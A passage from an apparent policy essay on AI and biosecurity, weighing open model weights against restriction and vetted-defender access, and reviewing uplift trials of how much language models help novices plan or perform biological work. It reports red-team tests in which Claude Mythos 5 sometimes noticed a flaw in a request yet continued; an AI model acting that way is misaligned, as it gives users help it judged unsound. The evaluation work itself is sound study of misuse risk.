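Supporters of open weights see safety benefits in openness as well as risks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). In the July letter, the signatories warn that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, quote an old programmers' saying, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which means that bugs are easy to find when enough people look for them.

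Much of the evidence in biosecurity comes from the companies that sell the models, and wide access addresses this problem. Anyone with the weights can repeat a test without asking the developer, or study whether a model's refusals survive retraining.

Published weights also make science easier to reproduce, because a saved copy of a model will be the same in five years. A laboratory that uses a hosted model depends on the provider to keep both the model and its filters unchanged. Constantinides and Quick (2026) complain in *Asking open models about molecular biology* that Claude's biology filters were erratic even within a single model release, refusing basic questions in the same week that they allowed a discussion of viral genomics.

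The comparison with open-source software fails when it comes to fixing flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in open-source software can publish a fix, and users install it because they want to be safe. Someone misusing a model has no reason to install a fix and will keep the old copy, so scrutiny can improve the next model while the dangerous one stays in circulation.

Dario Amodei raised a broader objection in a reply for Anthropic, published three days after the letter (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied wanting a ban. But he rejected the assumptions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to use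 the results to settle the question. Similarly, in a statement covered by The Decoder, protein designers supported open access in general but recognised a need to restrict systems with unresolved risks.

### Fairness, and who holds the power

The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more than 100 million people and has had more Ebola outbreaks than any other country. Until September 2026 it had no official access to Claude. Mbaya (2026), in *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party*, writes that Anthropic never explained why it had excluded the country or why it later granted access. Some Congolese users got around the block with VPNs, which hide a user's location, at the risk of losing their accounts. Mbaya allows that sanctions, payment systems or data law might have been the reason, and there is no sign that biosecurity was, but whatever the reason, Congolese epidemiologists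 had no official access.

Access can also disappear after it has been granted. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and it revoked the order on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. DW reported that Anthropic blocked access for every customer to be sure of complying, so even vetted organisations lost Mythos. A health ministry that had built its outbreak response around either model would have had to manage without it, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

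Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, finds that many African developers choose models for affordability, access and agency, and often pick Chinese open-weight ones. The Ugandan developer of Sunflower, a model for several languages, built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but used Google's Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions fit on a phone and can learn speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read. A similar model could take symptom reports by voice from village health workers.

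Unequal protection can hurt rich countries too. By November 2023, 80 per cent of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with about 34 per cent in low-income countries. NTI (2024), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites disease models in which this gap prolongs the pandemic and eventually causes more infections and deaths in rich countries as well. The World Economic Forum (2025) warns of a similar gap in preparedness if poorer countries lack AI tools.

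Fairness can also be a reason to restrict access. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that some of the risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, and recommends international regulation and stronger biosecurity there. A country with few intensive-care beds may gain the most from a free model but would also suffer the most from an engineered outbreak. Small open-weight models or cheap hosted ones could meet many of its needs without anyone publishing the weights of the most capable system.

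The worry about power is harder to address that way. Lambert and Xu describe Anthropic and OpenAI as a "duopoly" that is rapidly concentrating power, with open models as the only counterweight. Alexander contrasts living as "free yeomen" with living as "corporate serfs". In *Openness in AI development*, Giandana Gigena (2026) of the digital rights group Access Now presents openness as a way for people to gain more agency over AI. Access also differs within rich countries. In *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, Hammersley (2026) points to a mathematician at Anthropic who disproved the Jacobian conjecture with Claude and who can use the company's most advanced models and tools.

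Many of the letter's signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Anthropic, on the other side, sells access to closed models. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

### Do greater numbers win?

Having more defenders than attackers is enough for defence to win only if defenders' efforts add up and attacks can be stopped.

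Some defensive efforts become more effective as more people take part. If ten clinics each independently have a 20 per cent chance of noticing an unusual disease, the chance that at least one notices it is 89 per cent. DNA screening works the other way, because an attacker needs only one supplier that fails to check. If 20 suppliers each have a 95 per cent chance of screening properly, the chance that all of them do is about 36 per cent, and every additional supplier lowers it. Vaccine development depends mostly on the fastest team and on factories, so giving a thousand more people a good chatbot might not speed it up at all.

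The second condition causes more trouble. Stopping 99 attacks out of 100 would be a good result against bombs, but if the hundredth attack released a pathogen that spread easily from person to person, it could do more harm than the other 99 would have done together.

Supporters can fairly answer that defenders can still stop a released pathogen from causing a pandemic. An outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose that figure starts at three, and better ventilation, testing and masks each cut transmission by a third. Together they bring it down to about 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. The efforts of many people multiply in this way even against a pathogen nobody has seen before. But a language model can only help plan such measures, and someone still has to pay for the ventilation and persuade people to wear the masks.

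The argument also has a long-run version, in which rising capability on both sides eventually favours defenders. Cleaner air and faster vaccine development protect against many pathogens, so attackers gain less and less from getting better at designing them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models give this some theoretical support, though nobody has shown that biology behaves like the invasions and cyberattacks they describe.

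Even if it does, people remain vulnerable until those defences exist, and Amodei calls defence against pandemic viruses "a multi-year operational task in the best case". Supporters of wide access can reply that restriction might delay the defences, because the people building them need capable models too.

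## The case for giving vetted defenders stronger access first

Restriction and wide access each set one rule for everybody. Supporters of a third position think a model's effect on biosecurity depends on who has it and when. They would give a capable model to vetted defenders before the public, and use the interval to build defences before attackers get anything similar. This is now OpenAI's strategy. In its June 2026 action plan, OpenAI expects AI's biological capabilities to keep spreading and wants to build the strongest defensive applications "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm".

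### What a head start is worth

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an early-warning system for new viruses would take 24 months to build without a new model and 18 months with it. Suppose too that attackers will be able to get a comparable model elsewhere in nine months, whatever the new model's developer does.

If the developer releases the model to everyone today, attackers have it for 18 months before the warning system is ready. If the developer releases it to nobody, attackers get a substitute after nine months, but the system takes the full 24 months, which leaves a gap of 15 months. If only vetted defenders get the model, they finish the system in 18 months and attackers get a substitute after nine, so the gap is nine months.

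The ranking changes under different assumptions. Suppose wide release brought in enough extra help to finish the system in 12 months, and a comparable model were only three months away. Wide release would then leave a gap of 12 months and vetted access a gap of 15. If no comparable model were ever going to appear, withholding the model from everyone would be the surest way to keep attackers from using it. Vetted access therefore makes most sense when comparable models are bound to spread but will take a while, and how long they take depends largely on how fast open-weight models catch up.

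Defenders can also have a lead in capability. Vetted users of Anthropic's Mythos have this lead over Fable users as long as Anthropic keeps Fable's stricter filters on.

### Differential development and advance disclosure

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", the idea that societies should speed up beneficial technologies, especially protective ones, and slow down dangerous ones. Sandbrink and several colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 paper, urging governments and research funders to consider the order in which related technologies arrive. A fast vaccine platform is much more useful if it arrives before a new way of engineering viruses than after.

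Those proposals mostly concern separate technologies. A language model that explains virology is useful to both defenders and attackers, so its developer can't speed up the defensive uses and delay the rest, and can only choose which users get access first.

Computer security has long given defenders a head start. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes the details later. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, normally gives makers 90 days to produce a fix. By the time attackers read about the flaw, careful users have installed the fix.

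This works because the maker knows exactly what to repair and can copy the repair to every customer at almost no cost. Most biological defence lacks these advantages. A health agency with early access to a language model still doesn't know which pathogen an attacker will choose. Even when scientists know the pathogen, a vaccine takes far longer than the few days a software patch may need, and some people may not want it. OpenAI acknowledges in its plan that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, factories and clinics.

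The comparison holds better for the parts of biodefence that are software. Microsoft researchers tested whether AI design tools could get dangerous sequences past the screening programs that DNA suppliers use, and they worked with suppliers on a patch before publishing the study in *Science*. According to *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), Microsoft also worked with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, to arrange tiered access to the study's riskier data and tools.

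With Project Zero's deadline, everyone also knows when the private period ends. But OpenAI's action plan sets no date for giving the public the same access as vetted users, and no test of how good defences must be first. Without either, a head start could become a permanent restriction with exceptions for approved customers.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, an early scheme, grew out of the safeguards the company put on ChatGPT agent in 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Selected institutions that already have service agreements can ask their account representative for a less restricted version of OpenAI's services. That version gives more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks answers associated with weapons.

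GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models for life-sciences research, followed on 16 April 2026. At first, only enterprise customers in the United States could apply for access, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Early users included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, so the product served drug discovery before it served biodefence.

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May. Under this programme, OpenAI pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind to build defensive tools. On the same day, it opened the model to selected agencies of the US government and its allies.

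The June action plan makes these programmes part of a five-part agenda: giving defenders trusted access, speeding up medical countermeasures, building early-warning systems, improving diagnostics and outbreak response, and measuring the results. OpenAI leaves much of the work to others. It asks governments to fund the testing of AI-supported research and to support manufacturing capacity, since a model can't do the testing or manufacturing itself. The plan contains no budget, timetable or numerical target.

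### From application to revocation

A team that tests waste water for viruses would have to apply as an organisation to use GPT-Rosalind. The criteria in OpenAI's *Request access*, the form for the research preview, include legitimate research with a clear public benefit, a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person accountable for safety. The organisation must also limit access to people with an approved need, and whoever submits the form must pass a government ID check.

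If the team wants free use through Rosalind Biodefense, it also has to send OpenAI a project proposal, which should explain why AI is useful for the problem, what would count as success and how other people will get the results.

Approved organisations then get one of two levels of access, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* calls Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for "frontier biological work" and requires a further review. Only a limited set of organisations with Research access can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

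These users mostly get a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the June version, explains that the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI also left out the automatic monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its flagship models. The gain in ability is smaller. On a test that uses real laboratory protocols, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2 per cent and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 55.8 per cent. On a virology troubleshooting test, it scored below GPT-5.5, and OpenAI hadn't specifically trained it on virology. A virologist working on defence would therefore gain more from the looser restrictions than from any extra knowledge.

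OpenAI still forbids some uses. It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. Its action plan also excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading, and uses the US government's definition of that work.

Under the general access rules, approved organisations may use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work, and OpenAI bars them from offering it to outsiders through a customer-facing product. This restriction is awkward for defenders. The waste-water team, for example, could use the model to write a better detection program, but it couldn't let 50 city health departments put questions to the model through that program.

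After approval, OpenAI looks for signs of misuse through automated classifiers, account activity, information from the customer and, in some cases, specialist review. It also checks whether the work still matches the approved purpose. If the waste-water team began asking how to make a virus more stable, OpenAI could review its use even if each question looked harmless. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, so it supervises the organisations with the strongest models less closely and relies more on having chosen them well.

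If something goes wrong, OpenAI can ask for an explanation, narrow the organisation's access or end it. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate programme that gives vetted organisations access to the company's mainline models. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

### Comparable schemes and early evidence

Anthropic's nearest equivalents are Mythos and the exemptions from its biology classifiers, which both require vetting. Google DeepMind offers two levels of access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. According to Carter and Butchello, anyone can use a hosted version, and people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. They note that commercial developers often weigh business interests alongside the risk of misuse, and barring commercial users does little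 to identify dangerous people.

The evidence that OpenAI published with GPT-Rosalind is mainly test scores. In one evaluation with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, the model worked on unpublished RNA sequences. OpenAI reported in April that the best of the model's ten submissions beat more than 95 per cent of past human expert scores at predicting what the sequences do, and about 84 per cent at designing new ones. These results are impressive, but counting only the best of ten submissions raises the scores, and the task was closer to drug development than to outbreak response.

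The May announcement described plans for biodefence. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining how the model could help identify promising countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to add it to a system for screening enzymes. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, got access for its effort to produce vaccines within 100 days of a new threat, and its work included the Ebola outbreak then under way. These are sensible partners because they have the laboratories and staff that the model lacks. But the argument for giving defenders a head start depends on defences that work, and a list of partners doesn't show that they have built any.

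OpenAI's action plan sets the company a reasonable standard by calling for evaluations of both the misuse that models could enable and the defensive results that experts get from them. It also proposes trying AI-assisted work in preparedness exercises. If half the teams in such an exercise had GPT-Rosalind and half had only public models, the results would show directly what vetted access adds.

### The NTI framework

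OpenAI's rules suit one company's products. In January 2026, NTI published a framework by Carter and Butchello for biological design tools in general, many of which come from university laboratories. They interviewed people who had run or considered access controls, then collected comments from other experts and a workshop.

Their central idea is that the checks on a user should depend on how dangerous the tool is and whether the user gets a copy of it or only uses it on someone else's computer.

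| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model of many protein or genome sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus commonly used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
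| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

From level 2 upwards, hosting a tool lowers the requirement by one step, because the host can watch how people use it and keep the safeguards in place.

To check that someone is a "legitimate user", a developer might look for an institutional email address or membership of a relevant group. If access also requires a reason, the developer would confirm the user's identity by video call or official ID and look for a link to science, such as publications. A user with a specific project would have to show grant documents or institutional support, and the developer might call a colleague who knows the plans. DNA suppliers go further for risky orders, often asking for signed approval from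 a biosafety officer. They have more reason to be strict because they ship physical material, while a design tool produces only a file.

Carter and Butchello also argue that hosting models can widen access. People who lack the powerful computers or skill needed to run a downloadable model may be able to use a hosted one through a web page. This is a good answer to people who equate openness with fairness, though hosting doesn't help a clinic with a poor internet connection.

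The hardest step is deciding how dangerous a tool is. Three features raise a tool's danger rating: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms. But there is no settled method for turning these into a number, and many developers can't afford expert assessment, which would be the best way to do it. The rating would often be done by the same laboratory that wants its tool widely used.

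Checking users has a clear advantage over checking content because it doesn't depend on predicting what a new sequence will do. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that filters suit biology badly because nobody can yet make that prediction reliably, so a filter can miss a novel threat. They propose three levels of customer checks, modelled on banks' rules against money laundering. These checks require judging people's intentions, which is also hard.

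University laboratories also have little incentive to join. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, reports that these committees reward open code and open weights. Most wouldn't count a "managed access release" as a comparable achievement, and the laboratory would have to keep paying to host the tool. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap hosting, which would address the expense but wouldn't change what committees reward.

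### Who decides who is a defender?

OpenAI sells the product and also decides which defenders get access. The terms for its mainline biology programme let it suspend access at its "sole discretion" without a refund, and change the terms by posting an update. It doesn't give detailed feedback on the Biodefense proposals it rejects. A biosecurity group that had publicly criticised OpenAI and was then rejected might reasonably wonder whether the criticism had counted against it.

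Somebody still has to decide who gets access, and a company that hosts a model can see misuse and stop it quickly. Leaving the decision to governments would create its own problems. Some of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought scientists abroad might have trouble joining a platform run by the US government. One warned that researchers might not want to identify themselves if their interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

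Organisations that already know the people in their field may be better able to vet users. CEPI has committed to providing a platform for its own biological tools, and one participant in the NTI project suggested that journals could support platforms for the tools they publish. OpenAI could keep the power to cut off a user in an emergency while an outside body set the criteria for access and heard appeals. That would remove much of the objection to a company deciding who gets access, without making misuse harder to stop.

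### Americans and large institutions first

OpenAI initially favoured the United States in giving access to GPT-Rosalind. American companies could apply in April, and selected US and allied agencies followed in May. In early June, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that eligible organisations worldwide could use the preview. The international delay was about seven weeks, much shorter than the time needed to build a surveillance system. Rosalind Biodefense accepts applicants from any country, and CEPI's access could help people affected by Ebola who have no access themselves.

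Some defenders who are allowed to apply for access may still be unlikely to qualify. Carter and Butchello found that tests of legitimacy tend to favour well-known, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and one interviewee wanted a person to review applications instead of an automatic check. This bias matters for security as well as fairness, because an outbreak can start anywhere and the nearest laboratory may be little known and have few publications.

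Small teams would also find it harder to meet the security requirements. OpenAI's terms for mainline biology access call for regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate and a named lead for insider threats. A drug company has departments for this work, but a team of three scientists would have to make one member responsible for monitoring the other two.

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme is open to non-profits and small companies, and *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories on 15 October 2026. The sponsored access covers only US universities and doesn't let laboratories connect the model to their own software. A small university group outside the United States has to qualify under the rules for institutions or win a place in the Biodefense programme.

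Even a fair check takes time, and an outbreak may involve responders whom nobody thought to approve. Approving a broad range of hospitals, engineers and public health laboratories beforehand would help. Emergency access would also help if it were granted after a quicker check, monitored more closely to compensate, and set to expire after a few weeks.

### Insiders and stolen accounts

Vetting can't rule out an attack by someone who passes it. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, although a later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the institutional affiliation, expertise and legitimate purpose that an access programme looks for.

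The usual reply is that vetting leaves far fewer people to worry about. If 20,000 approved scientists could use an unfiltered model instead of 100 million members of the public, each scientist would have to be 5,000 times as dangerous, on average, for the total risk to be equal. That is more plausible than it sounds, because most members of the public couldn't make a weapon even with a very good model, while some of the scientists might need only a little help. Vetted access is still probably much safer than unfiltered access for everyone, but it is riskier than giving nobody an unfiltered model, and the defensive gains have to justify that added risk.

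Someone who steals a vetted user's account gets access without being vetted. OpenAI requires customers to control who can log in and to remove people who no longer need access. But GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no real-time blocking, so until someone noticed the theft, only the model's trained refusals would limit what the thief could do with it.

OpenAI could reduce both risks by fitting the safeguards to each approved project. A team that models epidemics does not need detailed laboratory help with dangerous viruses, so a filter could keep blocking such help on its account. A vaccine laboratory would need some of that help, so its account would remain more attractive to a thief.

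## How much language models help people who might attack

Whether to restrict access to models, allow wide access or vet users depends partly on how much a model would help someone who means harm. Most studies have had people answer biology questions or write plans at a computer, with and without a model. In 2025, one team also tested beginners in a laboratory for eight weeks. Models helped a lot with the computer tasks but much less with the laboratory work, and researchers still disagree about why.

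### Tests at a computer

RAND and OpenAI found no significant benefit from language models in their 2024 trials, but they graded only what participants wrote. In OpenAI's trial, biologists with PhDs gained 0.88 points on a ten-point accuracy scale, and students gained 0.25. Those gains could have been due to chance, but researchers have continued to examine in later trials whether models help experts or beginners more.

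The fullest computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), came two years later. It gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten had no scientific background and worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months, using models for some and only the internet for others. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. Most did one long task, with or without models, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and check one against another.

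Novices with language models got just over 17 per cent of answers right, compared with about 5 per cent for novices without them. That is roughly three and a half times as many, though they still got about five in six wrong. The odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high with models (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this odds ratio makes the difference in accuracy sound a little larger than it was.

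Experts working without AI also answered four of the task sets, and novices with models outscored them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with models, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. On a set about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4 per cent with the internet and 41.3 per cent with models, while experts scored 31.0 per cent. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5 per cent against 25.3 per cent for novices with models.

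The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had ample time. The written and multiple-choice results also depend on only ten people. Some participants had tested language models before, which may have made them better at using one than a typical beginner.

In a long virus-design task, people with models scored 53.4 per cent and people without them scored 58.2 per cent, which is no real difference. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part of the task, which was finding that paper. If so, much of a model's value to a beginner is in finding the right source. The result is weak evidence, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some of the models refused to answer.

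Models working alone often did better than novices using models. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 per cent, almost twice the score of novices using models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so a more trusting user might have gained more than the study measured. On Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very hard questions, though, novices using models scored 27.8 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for the best model alone. A few participants had found the exam's questions online, which may explain some of that lead.

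### Biologists working with Claude

Anthropic has published more trials of this kind than other developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, lists one trial by Anthropic and none by the other six. That trial tested weapon planning with Claude Opus 4 and found a 2.53-fold difference in scores. Participants worked for up to two days, and each group had only eight to ten people, so one or two unusually able people can change the ratio a good deal.

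Anthropic has also run trials with people who had more training. It gave biologists with PhDs, none of whom had worked on weapons or biodefence, 16 hours each to write a complete laboratory plan for producing a difficult virus that scientists had already described in print. Graders then looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the work.

Twelve biologists used Claude Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, and their plans averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans that people wrote with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's chart of overall marks, the Mythos Preview group appears to have earned 0.64 of the available marks and the six people with only the internet 0.37, though the internet group's score could be read as lower. On either reading the model helped, and Anthropic calls the difference significant.

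None of the plans would have worked as written, since even the best had two critical failures. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would treat an average below 1.8 critical failures per plan as a notable capability. It also points out that even with a perfect plan, most of the difficulty would remain in the laboratory work.

The results for older models show that such trials are noisy. People using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people using its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may really have been worse at this task, but each group had only ten people, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

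Mythos Preview also wrote five plans working alone as an agent with extra tools. These plans averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as those from biologists with PhDs who used the model. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, human users added little to what the model could produce alone.

Anthropic measures uplift against the tools that people had in 2023, when AI was much weaker. This is a sensible way to track the total change, since the baseline doesn't rise with every release, but it doesn't measure how much each new model adds to those already on the market.

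To test Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic had five teams of three use it to plan a catastrophic attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. They reported the least uplift in the most physical stages, acquiring and producing the agent. Every plan had critical gaps. Testers said the model tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. It also sometimes identified a flaw in a request but continued with it.

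Anthropic said a defensive exercise gave its strongest single sign that the model might replace rare experts, which is what its higher threshold describes. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, designed strategies to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

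The time saved is impressive even if the graders were far off. The ranking is weaker evidence, because generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five if the six teams had finished in random order. Every team also had the model, so the exercise couldn't show how the generalists would have ranked without it.

Newer models seem to save more time without producing plans that work. Anthropic found in September that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's November test, in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on harmless scientific problems. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without the model. The estimate for reports written with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that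 the model falls short of the higher threshold, but he isn't convinced that tests like these would reveal a dangerous model in advance.

The results of these trials are mixed on who benefits most. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one of them warned that people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that users got more out of Mythos 5 the more they already knew. Both could be true of trained scientists who move into a neighbouring field, because they don't know the specialist literature but know enough to question a bad answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also singles out this group.

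### The Active Site trial

All of these tests assessed only written answers. By early 2025, o3 was outscoring 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such advice to carry out laboratory work, and previous laboratory trials had involved ten people at most.

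That summer Active Site, a non-profit, ran a much larger trial, which a METR researcher helped lead. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

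Participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

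The trial used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, so it measured what the models could do rather than what their public versions would have answered. Most of the models were from the same generation as those Zhang and colleagues tested, so weaker models can't be the reason the laboratory results were so different.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 people without models (6.6 per cent).

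### Why nine successes settle so little

Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to show whether the models helped, made no difference or got in the way. If two more people with models had completed them, their group would have come out ahead. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

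Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish, many more than did. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. An effect as large as a tripling is therefore unlikely but not impossible.

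The team combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual ability and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. The analysis suggests a modest benefit, with language models making a beginner about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The probability of some benefit was 85.5 per cent. This is still the best single estimate of laboratory uplift for beginners, but it deserves less confidence than one from a planned analysis because the team did the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

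Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 intermediate steps. For 21 of these, more people with models than without completed the step. For each task, they estimated the probability that models helped people get further at between 81 and 96 per cent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a short summary of the trial, calls this "a positive trend".

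A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps aren't independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few people who start well can put their group ahead at every step. Getting started is still valuable, because a beginner who gives up at the reading stage will never finish, while one who is stuck near the end might finish with more time.

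Models seemed to help most with growing cells. Of the people who had models, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent. But with several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one significant result could occur by chance.

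The model group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while people without models became more confident that a model would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

The trial also left out several obstacles that an attacker would face. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to work in secret or combine the separate tasks into one process. The success rates are therefore much too high to apply to a real attempt. It is harder to say whether the measured uplift is too high or too low, because nobody knows how much a model would help with the obstacles the trial left out.

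The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. Before participants began work, the team also registered the main outcome it would measure.

### What went wrong in the DNA task

The low success rate could mean that beginners lacked the hands-on skill to use good advice, or that the models gave them bad advice. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back through the participants' notebooks and chats to find out which. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the DNA task. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right components and a suitable way to join them. They could do that part entirely at a computer, where a model should perform best.

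Sixty people in the model group asked for materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task. That made it look as if people knew what to do but failed to do it.

But many of the 56 had ordered the right components along with others, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used a correct combination in their last attempt. Four of those chose a method that wouldn't have worked, leaving 29 with a workable plan. The 12 people who succeeded at the practical stage were about 21 per cent of the 56, but 41 per cent of the 29.

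Rodriguez and colleagues are right to say only that success at the practical stage "could be as high as" 41 per cent, because people who pick the right components without a teacher are probably more careful than average at everything else too. Those who chose badly might have done worse than 41 per cent even with a correct plan.

The reanalysis also doesn't produce a new estimate of uplift, because its recount covers only people who had models. In the original analysis, Hong and colleagues found that the model group sent its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

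The most important finding for current policy is that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly written questions much better. Their better handling of such questions may matter more, since beginners often don't know what information to give a model. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. However, they studied the quality of the advice, and nobody has yet observed beginners following the improved advice.

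### How much does hands-on skill protect?

People who doubt that a chatbot could produce an effective attacker usually cite tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues use a version of this argument to explain why YouTube did so well. They suggest that people learn to keep a sample sterile, or to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, better from a demonstration than from text. If they are right, a model that writes better answers will still have this limit.

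Scientists at SecureBio think that this defence is overrated. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long a beginner would need to acquire each one:

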